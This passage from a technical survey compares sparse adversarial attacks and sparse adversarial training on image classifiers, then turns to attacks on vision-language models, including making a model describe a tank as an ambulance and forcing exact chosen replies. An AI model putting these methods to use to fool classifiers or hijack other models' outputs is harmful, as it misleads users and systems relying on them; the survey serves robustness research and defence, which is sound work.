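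The similar totals also suggest that the positions these attacks used were fairly similar in sensitivity. If a few thousand positions had been far more sensitive than the rest, the homotopy attack should have needed a much smaller total than SAPF. But in Zhu and colleagues' runs, GreedyFool needed a total of 291 at the same magnitude limit as the homotopy attack, so a poor choice of positions still makes the total much larger.

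### The cost of fixing the target

Success rates at a single k can make targeted attacks look much harder than untargeted ones or almost as easy. SAIF's targeted success rate on Inception v3 is 75 percentage points below its untargeted rate at k = 1,000 but only 10 points below at k = 3,000. With limits of 10 levels and 1,000 pixels, GreedyFool succeeds in 85.57% of untargeted attacks and 8.20% of targeted ones. The gap is widest when k is large enough for most untargeted attacks but too small for most targeted ones, and it closes when both succeed.

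The number of positions each kind of attack needs is a steadier measure. Zhu and colleagues ran both kinds with a magnitude limit of 12.75 levels and reached 100% success every time, so the average numbers of positions are directly comparable. The positions counted in the table are channel values.

| Data and network | Attack | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | Homotopy | 72 | 165 | 2.3 |
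| CIFAR-10, small network | GreedyFool | 116 | 289 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Homotopy | 74 | 248 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | GreedyFool | 192 | 668 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | Homotopy | 387 | 2,706 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | GreedyFool | 1,128 | 10,837 | 9.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the ratio of targeted to untargeted changes depends more on the network than on the attack, even though GreedyFool changes up to 2.7 times as many values as the homotopy attack. The two networks would look equally vulnerable in an untargeted test alone, because the homotopy attack needs almost the same number of changes on each, but a targeted homotopy attack needs 50% more changes on ResNet-18 than on the other network. ResNet-18 is also the more accurate of the two (93% against 80%).

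On ImageNet, an attack with a fixed target changes seven to ten times as many positions as an untargeted one. This is close to the factor of more than eight that Carlini and Wagner found on the same network with no magnitude limit. The factor is probably larger than on CIFAR-10 because an untargeted attack can choose from 999 wrong classes, many of which resemble the right one. Few changes may be needed for an image of one dog breed to be classified as another, whereas a random target is usually unrelated to the image.

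For each ImageNet image, Zhu and colleagues recorded the easiest and hardest of nine random targets. The attack changed an average of 2,399 channel values for the easiest target and 3,065 for the hardest, a difference of only 28%. Even the easiest target required about six times as many changes as an untargeted attack, so nine random draws rarely include a class close to the original. A tester who wants to know the worst realistic case should include targets that resemble the original class as well as random ones.

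Part of the measured gap between targeted and untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 comes from the test set-up. The nine targets cover every wrong class, so reaching the easiest one is the same task as an untargeted attack. On the small network, however, the homotopy attack had to change 110 values for the easiest target and 72 for an untargeted attack. The two tests used different loss functions and different samples of images, which must account for the discrepancy. The average target required 165 changed values, which is 2.3 times the untargeted figure but 1.5 times the figure for the easiest target. Running both kinds of attack on the same images with matching losses would avoid this problem.

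### Capping the changes in an ℓ1 attack

In an October 2026 study, Shirian and colleagues take attacks that limit only the total change and ask how much success remains when each value may also change only slightly. All their attacks are untargeted, and they don't limit the number of positions changed.

The experiments give each of three attacks an ℓ1 budget B and add a cap c on the change to any one channel value. Channel values range from 0 to 1, so a cap of c = 1 has no effect. The experiments then lower the cap in steps from 64/255 to 2/255. APGD-ℓ1 is projected gradient descent with an adaptive step size, SLIDE changes only the positions with the largest 1% of gradient entries, and FMN-ℓ1 looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

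After each step, an attack must return to the nearest perturbation that meets the budget, the cap and the valid pixel range. Let v be the proposed perturbation and lᵢ and uᵢ the lowest and highest changes that the cap and the pixel range allow at position i. The nearest allowed perturbation z is

zᵢ = clip(sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), lᵢ, uᵢ).

The formula shrinks every proposed change by the same amount λ, sets it to zero if nothing is left, and then clips it to its range. If clipping alone keeps the total change within the budget, λ is zero. Otherwise, the total change falls steadily as λ rises, so the program can find the right λ by repeatedly halving an interval. Shirian and colleagues halve it 32 times.

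The five-position example from the gradient attacks shows why the order of shrinking and clipping matters. The proposed changes were (+8, +14, −12, +4, −16) levels, and clipping alone gives (+8, +5, −10, +4, −3), a total change of 30. If the budget is 20, shrinking the proposed changes by λ = 4 levels gives (+4, +10, −8, 0, −12), and clipping then gives (+4, +5, −8, 0, −3), which totals 20. Positions 2 and 5 keep their full allowed change because the proposed changes went far beyond it. Clipping first and then shrinking by 2 levels gives (+6, +3, −8, +2, −1), which also totals 20 but is further from the proposal.

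#### What survives the cap

The main tests run three attacks on two networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, which makes 18 settings. None of the networks was adversarially trained. The budget is 4 for the CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. For each setting, Shirian and colleagues report the tightest cap that keeps at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success. This cap had a median of 8/255 and was never above 32/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success, while the median largest change fell by 80%.

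The selection rule guarantees at least 95% of the uncapped success, so the 97% result is less informative than the size of the selected caps, which depends on the threshold. The median cap is 8/255 when the rule requires 90% or 95% of the uncapped success, and 32/255 when it requires 99%.

To measure how widely a perturbation is spread, Shirian and colleagues use its effective support:

S = (Σ|δᵢ|)² / Σδᵢ².

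Effective support, S, equals n if n positions change by equal amounts. If the changes are unequal, S is smaller than the number of changed positions. For example, one change of 8 levels and eight changes of 1 level give S = 16² / 72, or about 3.6, although nine positions change. A perturbation with an effective support of 2,000 can therefore easily exceed a limit of 2,000 changed positions. At the selected caps, the median increase in effective support was 177%.

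The table gives the ImageNet results.

| Network | Attack | Selected cap | Success without cap | Success under cap | Effective support multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | APGD-ℓ1 | 4/255 | 89.03% | 84.99% | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50 | SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.29% | 83.42% | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50 | FMN-ℓ1 | 8/255 | 89.69% | 88.77% | 3.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | APGD-ℓ1 | 4/255 | 63.50% | 67.25% | 7.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | SLIDE | 8/255 | 71.12% | 68.25% | 1.6 |
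| ViT-B/16 | FMN-ℓ1 | 16/255 | 76.00% | 74.00% | 2.7 |

For SLIDE, the uncapped and capped runs also used different projections, so the change in its success is not due to the cap alone.

#### How many positions the capped attack needs

In the ResNet-50 case with APGD-ℓ1, where each position can change by at most c = 4/255, a perturbation that uses the full ℓ1 budget of 20 must change at least 20 ÷ (4/255) = 1,275 positions. Its effective support is also at least 1,275, because Σδᵢ² can't exceed c · Σ|δᵢ|.

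The capped attack spread its changes more widely. Shirian and colleagues measured the ℓ1 norm of each successful capped perturbation, then ran the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as its limit. The capped perturbations had a median effective support of 1,769.5, compared with 215.2 for the uncapped ones, and a median largest change of 4 levels, compared with 117. Since each pair had the same total change, the difference comes from how the attack distributes it. The uncapped attack succeeded on 96.95% of these images.

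The study does not report how many positions changed, but the number can be roughly estimated from how concentrated the changes were. In the capped perturbations, the largest 1% of the changes accounted for a median of 84.62% of the total change, and the largest 5% for essentially all of it. A 224-by-224 image has 150,528 channel values, so a typical perturbation changed more than 1,500 of them, with nearly all of the change in about 7,500. A tester with a position limit of 1,000 would have to reject most of these perturbations, although they are small and fairly sparse.

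These results fit reasonably well with SAIF's. With k = 500 and ε at 10 levels, SAIF's limits allow a total change of 19.6, almost the same as the budget of 20. With these limits, SAIF's untargeted success on ResNet-50 was 73.09%, compared with 88.77% for FMN-ℓ1 under a cap of 8/255. The targeted attacks on Inception v3, which used random targets, needed a total change of about 112, more than five times this budget. The finding that a cap reduces success only slightly may therefore not hold for targeted attacks, and Shirian and colleagues did not test whether it does.

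#### Clipping afterwards, and incomplete searches

In a control experiment, Shirian and colleagues compared respecting the cap throughout the search with clipping the finished perturbation, using 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 and a cap of 16/255. FMN-ℓ1 succeeded on 91.94% of images when it respected the cap at every step but on only 3.83% with clipping at the end, a gap of 88 percentage points. For APGD-ℓ1, the figures were 92.21% and 46.72%. Clipping probably reduces FMN-ℓ1's success more because this attack stops at the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so removing almost any part of it restores the correct label. APGD-ℓ1 uses its budget to push the loss as high as it can, so its perturbations can lose more before they fail.

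On ViT-B/16, APGD-ℓ1 succeeded more often with a cap than without one, the same anomaly as in the homotopy figures. At a cap of 32/255 it reached 78.75%, 15 points above its uncapped rate. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without a cap, so the uncapped search missed many solutions, and using it as the baseline understates how much the tighter cap reduces success. The 67.25% at 4/255 is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate the attack achieved.

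Shirian and colleagues tested this with repeated runs on 700 ImageNet images and ResNet-50. After one run, APGD-ℓ1 succeeded on 88.71% of images without a cap and 92.71% with a cap of 64/255. Keeping the highest-loss result of five runs raised these rates to 92.43% and 94.43%, which halved the gap. On the same set of CIFAR-10 images, APGD-ℓ1 alone succeeded on 96.20%, and a standard set of ℓ1 attacks run together succeeded on 98.50%. The main finding held under stronger searches, as APGD-ℓ1 with five restarts still kept 95.8% of its uncapped success on CIFAR-10 under the selected cap.

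#### Mixed results on adversarially trained models

On four adversarially trained models, the median selected cap rose from 8/255 to 64/255. These models already resist the attacks. APGD-ℓ1 succeeded on only 8.65% of images for a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ1 attacks, and its success rate was nearly as high under a cap of 32/255. For a model trained against three norms at once, APGD-ℓ1 and SLIDE both needed a cap of 64/255.

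Two models trained against ℓ∞ attacks gave the least consistent results. On both, APGD-ℓ1 fell below 95% of its uncapped success under every cap, which makes sense if training on small changes leaves large ones as the main weakness. But SLIDE kept all of its uncapped success on the ImageNet model with a cap of 4/255, so the two attacks lead to opposite conclusions about whether that model is vulnerable mainly to large changes.

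## How the model, its training and the input affect success

The capped ℓ1 attacks gave mixed results on adversarially trained models, partly because those models were trained on different kinds of perturbation. A model tends to resist the kind it was trained on much better than other kinds. Almost all the evidence on training comes from untargeted attacks, and most of it comes from attacks with no limit on magnitude.

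### Training on small changes and on large ones

In 2019, Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network in five ways and attacked each version on 500 test images, counting any wrong label as a success. They trained one version on clean images only, one against ℓ∞ perturbations, one against ℓ2 perturbations, and two against sparse perturbations. For one of the sparse versions, the training perturbations could change up to 20 whole pixels by any amount (ℓ0 training). For the other, they could change up to 120 pixels within the limits of the σ-map, which depend on local texture.

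| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 100 pixels within the σ-map | Robust accuracy, 10 pixels, any magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 88.4% | 27.6% | 2.2% |
| ℓ∞ | 79.9% | 50.4% | 10.8% |
| ℓ2 | 80.4% | 53.2% | 13.8% |
| ℓ0 | 82.3% | 34.6% | 46.0% |
| σ-map | 76.2% | 62.8% | 5.6% |

The σ-map figures come from projected gradient descent and the others from CornerSearch. Each was the strongest attack in its columns. Dividing by clean accuracy gives approximate attack success rates. Under the σ-map, the attack succeeded on about 69% of correctly classified pictures for the plain model, 37% after ℓ∞ training and 18% after σ-map training.

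The ranking of the five defences depends on the attack. The ℓ0-trained model ranks first and the σ-map-trained model fourth when the attack can change 10 pixels by any amount. When the σ-map keeps the changes small, the σ-map-trained model ranks first and the ℓ0-trained model fourth. A tester who ran only the attack with unlimited magnitude would therefore rank the σ-map-trained model fourth, even though it is the best defence against small changes.

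An ℓ∞-trained model is the natural baseline for a test that limits both how many input values change and how much each one changes, because ℓ∞ training also covers sparse perturbations within its magnitude limit. The training doesn't guarantee that the model will resist them.

ℓ∞ training helps much less against large changes. Modas and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SparseFool and found that ℓ∞ training raised the median share of changed pixels from 1.27% (about 13 pixels) to 2.44% (about 25), which is still very few.

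On MNIST, the apparent benefit of adversarial training depends heavily on the attack. Croce and Hein tested a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and allowed changes of any size to 15 pixels. Robust accuracy was 96.0% under SparseFool, 60.0% under projected gradient descent and 0.0% under CornerSearch. The CornerSearch result casts doubt on Lin and colleagues' later conclusion that adversarial training works especially well on simple data. Their sparse attack succeeded on at most 14.6% of MNIST images for adversarially trained models, compared with 66.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.1% on ImageNet, but it may have missed many perturbations on MNIST.

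### Sparse adversarial training

Adversarial training needs a new attack for every batch of training images, so the attack has to be both fast and strong. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, found that a model trained with Croce and Hein's ℓ0 training settings kept 56.0% robust accuracy against the attack used in its training, with up to 20 pixels changed by any amount, but only 2.4% against a stronger set of attacks.

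Their own attack, Sparse-PGD, multiplies a mask by a set of magnitudes, as SAIF does, but its mask is always binary. It keeps a score for each pixel, and in each iteration it

1. switches on the k pixels with the highest scores,
2. computes the gradient of the loss at the resulting image,
3. moves the magnitudes by a fixed step in the direction given by the gradient's sign, and
4. adjusts the scores using the gradient.

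The mask changes only when the ranking of the scores changes, so the search can get stuck on one set of pixels. If the mask stays the same for three iterations and the attack has not succeeded, the attack draws new random scores. One version updates magnitudes only at the selected pixels, while another updates them at every pixel, so that a pixel that enters the mask later already has a useful change.

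Zhong and Liu use 20 iterations of this attack per batch in two training methods, sAT and sTRADES. sAT trains the model to label perturbed images correctly. sTRADES trains it to label clean images correctly and to give similar predictions for the clean and perturbed versions. Both methods allow more changed pixels in training than in the test (120 instead of 20 on CIFAR-10).

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacks change 20 pixels by any amount. The test combines both versions of Sparse-PGD with the random-swap attack Sparse-RS, and an image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail to change its predicted label.

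| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞, four models | 84.6% to 92.4% | 5.3% to 6.7% |
| ℓ2, four models | 89.8% to 95.2% | 4.9% to 14.1% |
| ℓ1, two models | 76.2% and 80.7% | 16.8% and 16.9% |
| Croce and Hein's ℓ0 training | 77.5% | 2.4% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |

sTRADES has by far the highest robust accuracy and loses only four points of clean accuracy. However, Zhong and Liu's other results show that the true robust accuracies of the sparsely trained models must be lower. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the sAT model kept 61.2% robust accuracy when any 200 pixels could change. When the changes had to form two patches of 10 by 10 pixels, it kept only 10.0%. Two such patches contain at most 200 pixels, so every one of those perturbations was also allowed in the test with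 scattered pixels. The scattered search missed them, and the model's robust accuracy for k = 200 is at most about 10%.

The same check, with two 3-by-3 patches that contain at most 18 pixels, lowers the robust accuracy of sTRADES on CIFAR-10 to 46.7%. Zhong and Liu interpret the patch results as a failure to resist unfamiliar types of perturbation. They may be right, because a search for scattered pixels during training will seldom produce a patch. Training on patches helped, and a model trained on pairs of 10-by-10 patches kept 35.8% accuracy against them.

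Zhong and Liu limited both the number of changed pixels and the magnitude of the changes in one experiment, but only on an ordinarily trained ResNet-34. The changes had to fill a fixed shape, and the attack chose where to put it. The model had 83.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet-100. A circle of 208 pixels reduced its accuracy to 44.2% with ε at 8 levels and to 8.8% with ε at 64. A letter "A" of 1,747 pixels reduced it to 2.0% at 8 levels. These tests don't show how models trained with sAT or sTRADES would perform against small changes. In Croce and Hein's comparison, ℓ0 training added only seven points of robust accuracy under the σ-map, so its protection may carry over poorly to such changes.

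### Why fast sparse training needs a smoother loss

Twenty attack steps per batch make training slow. On a single graphics processor, sAT takes about five hours on CIFAR-10 and 325 hours on ImageNet-100. A one-step attack takes much less computation, but Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that training with one reduced sAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 36.2% to 0.0%.

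In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the model becomes robust to the weak attack used in training but not to stronger ones. With ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training, the usual cause is badly chosen magnitudes, and a scaled-down version of the same perturbation can still fool the model. Zhong and colleagues tested this on a model trained with one-step sparse attacks of 20 pixels. The model correctly classified 77.5% of clean test images, 69.1% with the perturbation at a fifth of its strength and 90.4% at full strength. Rescaling therefore did not expose the weakness, although stronger attacks succeeded on every image. Their perturbations were also far from the one-step ones, which suggests that badly chosen positions caused the failure.

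Allowing more pixels to change during training makes the one-step attack more likely to include the important ones, but also makes training unstable. With 120 pixels, clean accuracy fell to 32.5%.

Zhong and colleagues trace the instability to the shape of the loss. Training works best if the gradient of the loss changes gradually as the weights change. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two settings of the weights, and δ₁ and δ₂ the worst allowed perturbations for each. If the network's scores and their gradients change smoothly, the loss under attack, L, satisfies

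‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C,

where A, B and C depend on the network. The first term vanishes as the weights approach each other, but the second need not. A tiny change in the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the best one to attack, and the training gradient then jumps.

The possible jump depends on how far apart two allowed perturbations can be. With CIFAR-10 values scaled from 0 to 1, two perturbations that each change 120 pixels by any amount can be about 27 apart in straight-line distance. The largest distance is about 7 for an ℓ1 budget of 24, and 3.5 for an ℓ∞ limit of 8 levels. Distance is not the full explanation, because Zhong and colleagues measured higher loss curvature for sparse training than for ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training even when the sparse attack changed only one pixel, and one-pixel perturbations can be at most about 2.4 apart. The size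 of the individual changes may also matter.

They smooth the loss in two ways. Soft labels replace a target of 100% for the correct class with a less extreme set of probabilities, which limits how quickly the loss can change with the weights. A trade-off loss averages the losses on clean and perturbed images:

(1 − α) · L(clean) + α · L(perturbed), with α between 0 and 1.

This multiplies the term B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ by α. A smaller α makes the loss smoother but gives the perturbed images less weight, so it may make the model less robust.

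TRADES, the loss used in sTRADES, combines both methods and uses the model's predictions on clean images as the soft labels. Self-adaptive training takes its soft labels from a running average of the model's earlier predictions. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after one-step training, again with 20 pixels changed by any amount.

| One-step method | Alone | With self-adaptive training | With self-adaptive training and random noise |
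|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% | 61.4% | 63.0% |

Soft labels account for most of the improvement, since the trade-off loss alone barely helps. The best combination takes 50 minutes to train and slightly exceeds the 61.7% robust accuracy that the original sTRADES reached in five and a half hours. On ImageNet-100, it takes 44 hours and reaches about 72%, compared with 359 hours and about 76% for the original. These tests use the same set of attacks that missed the patches, so the true robust accuracy may be much lower.

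Limiting both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change should make the problem milder. If 120 pixels can each change by at most 8 levels per channel, two allowed perturbations are at most about 1.2 apart, less than in ordinary ℓ∞ training. Much of the roughness probably comes from leaving the magnitude unlimited, so training a model against sparse, small changes may not require all of this smoothing.

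### How the norm and the training change a perturbation's sparsity

Training can also affect how many positions a successful attack has to change. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) compared untargeted attacks on nine networks and four sets of images. They limited the ℓp norm of the perturbation, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), for p from 1 to 2. This norm is the total absolute change at p = 1 and the straight-line distance at p = 2.

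In a linear model, the best perturbation for p above 1 changes each position in proportion to |wᵢ|^(1/(p − 1)), where wᵢ is its gradient entry, until the position reaches the end of its valid range. Before that limit, a position half as sensitive as another gets a change half as large at p = 2, a quarter as large at p = 1.5 and a sixteenth as large at p = 1.25. Lowering p therefore concentrates the perturbation on the most sensitive positions.

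Duhme and colleagues measured this concentration instead of counting changed positions, because they consider tiny changes invisible anyway. One of their measures, the Hoyer measure, can be written with the effective support S that Shirian and colleagues used:

Hoyer = (√N − √S) / (√N − 1),

where N is the number of input values. It is 1 if a single value changes and 0 if all values change equally. For a CIFAR-10 image, an effective support of 100 values gives 0.83 and one of 1,000 gives 0.44.

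Sparsity generally fell as p rose, but it had a peak near p = 1.3. On adversarially trained models, perturbations were sparsest at that peak rather than at p = 1 (the ℓ1 norm). The algorithm may be partly responsible, because the experiment used one attack at p = 1 and another for all higher values. The paper also contradicts itself on which attack gives sparser results near p = 1. The paper's preferred range of 1.3 to 1.5 balances sparsity against smoothness, but a tester with a fixed k has no reason to want smoothness.

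Duhme and colleagues trained models on adversarial images, drawing p at random between 1 and 2 for each image. Successful attacks on these models with p near 1 had to change a larger part of the image, and in some cases almost all of it. They conclude that such training is particularly effective against sparse attacks. But they set the attack's strength separately for each model, at the level that cut its accuracy to a third, so more robust models faced larger perturbations. A larger perturbation can require changing more positions even if the training does nothing specific against sparse attacks. Shirian and colleagues' attacks also needed larger individual changes on most of the adversarially trained models they tested. This suggests that adversarial training can make it harder to limit both the number of positions changed and the size of each change.

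### Architecture and image size

Architecture affects success, but the evidence doesn't support a general ranking. SAIF reached more of its targets on ResNet-50 than on Inception v3 at small k. Duhme and colleagues found transformers, especially the ViT models, harder to attack than convolutional networks when p was small. Zhong and Liu tested both small and large ℓ∞-trained networks, whose robust accuracies were all within 1.4 points of each other. Those networks also differed in their training data and methods, which could hide a small effect of size.

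A comparison between architectures can also depend on whether the changed pixels are given as a percentage or a number. Modas and colleagues report the median percentage of pixels that SparseFool changed on ImageNet, with any magnitude and any wrong label allowed. The last column gives the equivalent number of pixels, assuming each network received images of its usual size (299 by 299 for Inception v3 and 224 by 224 for the others).

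| Network | Share of pixels changed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.14% | 125 |
| VGG-16 | 0.18% | 90 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.23% | 115 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.29% | 146 |

Inception v3 is the easiest of the four models to fool when measured by the percentage of pixels that must be changed, but the second hardest when measured by the number of pixels. Its percentage is low partly because its input images have more pixels.

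The same problem is worse when the datasets differ. Imtiaz and colleagues report the following rates for SAIF in targeted attacks, with ε set to 10 levels and k counted in channel values.

| Data and network | k | Share of the input | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 60 | 1.95% | 22.25% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 100 | 3.26% | 29.26% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 1,000 | 0.37% | 14.28% |
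| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 5,000 | 1.86% | 100% |

When nearly 2% of the input is changed, the attack succeeds every time on the ImageNet network and about one time in five on the CIFAR-10 network. But that share is 5,000 values on ImageNet and 60 on CIFAR-10, which allows 83 times as much total change on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network looks more vulnerable when the comparison is by number of values, since changing 100 values reaches more targets there than changing 1,000 does on ImageNet. Neither comparison isolates the effect of image size, because the networks, images and numbers of classes also differ. SAIF's mask may also change more than k values.

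Enlarging a 32-by-32 picture to 224 by 224 turns each original pixel into a block of 49. If the network responds only to the average of each block, an attacker must change all 49 pixels to match the effect of changing the original one. The number of pixels the attack requires then grows 49-fold, while their share of the image stays the same. If each new pixel were instead as influential as an old one, the number would stay the same and the share would shrink 49-fold. SparseFool's results fall between these cases. From ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to ResNet-101 on ImageNet, the number of changed pixels rises about ninefold, and their share falls to less than a fifth of its CIFAR-10 value.

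Enlarged images can therefore make k misleading. Zhong and Liu resized photographs of German traffic signs, some as small as 15 by 15 pixels, to 224 by 224, and allowed changes to 600 pixels. On a sign that was originally 32 by 32, those 600 pixels cover the area of about 12 original pixels. To separate the model's effect from that of the limits, a tester should attack different models with the same images at the same size, and report k, its share of the input and the total change kε. To study the effect of image size, the tester should vary the size but keep the pictures and the architecture fixed.

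### Where the changes fall

Some positions matter much more than others. As a control, Modas and colleagues changed randomly chosen values to 0 or 255, matching SparseFool's median number of changes in each colour channel. This changed the label of 10% to 18% of ImageNet pictures, depending on the network, whereas SparseFool changed the label of every picture.

It is less clear whether the important positions lie on the object that the label describes. Imtiaz and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 with the boxes that ImageNet's annotators drew around objects. Their localization score is

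number of changed positions inside the box / (size of the box + number of changed positions outside it).

SAIF scored 0.126 in untargeted attacks and 0.118 in targeted ones, compared with 0.006 for SparseFool and TSAA and 0.001 for GreedyFool. Imtiaz and colleagues conclude that SAIF's perturbations correspond best to the meaningful parts of the image. They say the targeted score is lower because an untargeted attack only has to weaken the true class, while a targeted attack also has to introduce features of another.

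The score is a poor measure of location, however, because it also depends on how many positions change. It cannot exceed k divided by the size of the box, and the experiment's description gives k as 2,000 in one place and 200 in another. If the box covers a quarter of a 299-by-299 image, changing 2,000 channel values gives a score of at most 0.03, or 0.09 if each change falls on a different pixel and the score counts pixels. SAIF's average of 0.126 therefore requires fairly small boxes or more than 2,000 changes, which its fractional mask allows. With the quarter-image box, about 54,000 changes scattered at random over the channel values would also score 0.126.

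A fairer measure is the share of changed positions that fall inside the box, divided by the box's share of the image. Random placement gives 1 on average for any k, and a higher value means the changes concentrate on the object.

In the example pictures selected by Modas and colleagues, SparseFool often changes pixels around an animal's head, but not consistently at the eyes, ears or nose. When it attacks three different networks with the same picture, it changes pixels in the same general area but in different patterns.

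Under a σ-map, a picture with a plain background gives the attacker fewer positions to use, because flat areas cannot change.

### The original class and the target

Zhu and colleagues found that some targets require perturbing more positions than others. An untargeted attack can end at whichever class is easiest to reach. In eight example animal pictures from Zhong and Liu, every wrong label is another animal, and several are close relatives, such as a cock labelled as a hen and a loggerhead labelled as a leatherback turtle.

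The target may also affect where the changes fall. Imtiaz and colleagues used SAIF to attack the same pictures of animals with two targets each. SAIF mostly changed the face when the target was another animal, and the body when the target was an object. This pattern is plausible, since faces help to distinguish animals, but the evidence comes from only a few pictures. A proper test would compare many pairs of classes and count the changes in labelled regions.

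In some of Modas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 examples, the perturbation resembles part of the new class. When the label changes from "bird" to "plane", the altered pixels suggest wings or a tail, and when the new label is "deer", they suggest antlers. These attacks were untargeted, so the resemblance appeared without anyone choosing the new label.

Lin and colleagues divide such changes into "obscuring noise", which hides features of the true class, and "leading noise", which adds features of the new one. Their main example is a picture of a candle that VGG-16 labels as toilet tissue after the attack. They compare the clean and altered images with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions contributing most to a class's score. For the clean image, it highlights the wick. In the altered image, some changes cover the wick and others lie within a shape resembling a roll of tissue. In a second example,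 the attack changes the label from canoe to wing. Each example relies on visual interpretation of a single picture, and the attack has no effective limit on the magnitude of the changes.

The distinction can be measured. For a perturbation δ, an original class c and a target t, the change in the target's score relative to the original's is approximately

Σ δᵢ · ∂fₜ/∂xᵢ − Σ δᵢ · ∂f_c/∂xᵢ.

The first sum is the leading effect, and the second, with its minus sign, is the obscuring effect. Papernot and colleagues' saliency map attack already used a similar pair of quantities to choose pixels. One position can contribute to both effects, so the two kinds of noise don't have to be in separate regions. The approximation works best for small changes, so it suits joint limits better than it suits Lin and colleagues' own perturbations.

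An untargeted attack can succeed just by obscuring evidence for the original class, but a targeted attack can do so only if the target class already ranks second. Measuring both sums across many images would show how much of the added difficulty of a targeted attack comes from having to add evidence for the target.

The table lists the direction of each effect. "Pictures" means selected examples without a count.

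| Property | Effect | Criterion | Magnitude limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training | lowers success, most clearly for small changes | untargeted | with σ-map and without | counts |
| Training on sparse changes of any size | lowers success for similar attacks, only slightly under the σ-map | untargeted | with σ-map and without | counts |
| Training within the σ-map | lowers success under the σ-map, hardly at all for large changes | untargeted | with σ-map and without | counts |
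| Smoother loss in one-step sparse training | lowers success | untargeted | none | counts |
| Training on mixed ℓp norms | successful attacks change more of the image | untargeted | none | counts |
| Architecture | changes success, with no general order | both | with and without | counts |
| Larger images | more success for the same share of the input, less for the same k in some comparisons | targeted | yes | counts, but networks and data differ |
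| Changes grouped in patches | raises measured success on sparsely trained models | untargeted | none | counts |
| Changes on the labelled object | effect on success unknown | both | none | flawed score and pictures |
| Flat areas in the picture | fewer positions available | either | σ-map | follows from the definition |
| Harder target class | more positions needed | targeted | yes | counts |
| Animal or object as target | changes fall on the face or the body | targeted | not stated | pictures |
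| Obscuring and leading noise | effect on success unknown | not stated | none | pictures |

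## Results on vision-language and robot-control models

A vision-language model takes an image, usually with a question or instruction, and replies in free text. An attacker can therefore target a specific reply rather than just a label, and a tester has to decide how closely the model's output must match that target to count as a success.

### From a picture to a reply

The picture first goes through an image encoder, a network that cuts it into square patches and turns them into lists of numbers called tokens. A small network then converts these tokens into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the question and generates its reply one token at a time. It never receives the pixels, so a perturbation can affect the reply only by changing the image tokens. In most current encoders, every patch exchanges information with the others, so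 a change to a few pixels can alter tokens across the whole picture.

Many encoders come from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar encodings. CLIP can also classify a picture without a language model, by comparing it with a short text for each label and picking the label whose text is closest. Because many systems share an open encoder, an attacker may need access only to the encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses the encoder to make a model describe a military tank as an ambulance.

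A targeted response can now be a class, the answer to one question, an exact sentence, or a description that stays consistent under further questions, and these goals differ greatly in difficulty. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, count a success only if the reply matches a chosen sentence character for character. They let every pixel change by up to 16 levels and tested projected gradient descent on the open model InternVL-2.5. The model gave the chosen sentence in 92.8% of tests when asked the question used to compute the perturbation, 34.1% when that question was reworded, and 3.5% when asked an unrelated one. Their own attack reached 95.7% even on unrelated questions. A targeted success rate for these models therefore means little unless the tester also reports which questions were asked.

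### XSPA: an X of changed pixels

In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) restrict the attack in advance to pixels on two diagonal lines that form an X. The lines cover 1,532 pixels of a 384-by-384 picture, or 1.04%, so the attack can change up to 4,596 channel values. It chooses the new values using the gradients of a CLIP encoder. Its loss pulls the picture's encoding towards texts about the target and away from texts about the true content, and penalises large or abrupt changes along the lines. Hu and colleagues then give the altered pictures, without further changes, to captioning and question-answering models.

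The perturbations are sparse, but they aren't small by the usual ℓ∞ standard. The ablations and the appendix tests use a magnitude limit of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 64 levels, which is eight times the common limit of 8. The main tables have no separately stated limit. In the appendix tests, the average absolute change over the whole picture is 0.0018, for a total of about 800, or 44 levels per channel value on the X. The targeted attacks on Inception v3 needed a total of about 112, though on a different network and smaller pictures.

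The main results are untargeted. The classification test uses 300 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with 80 possible labels.

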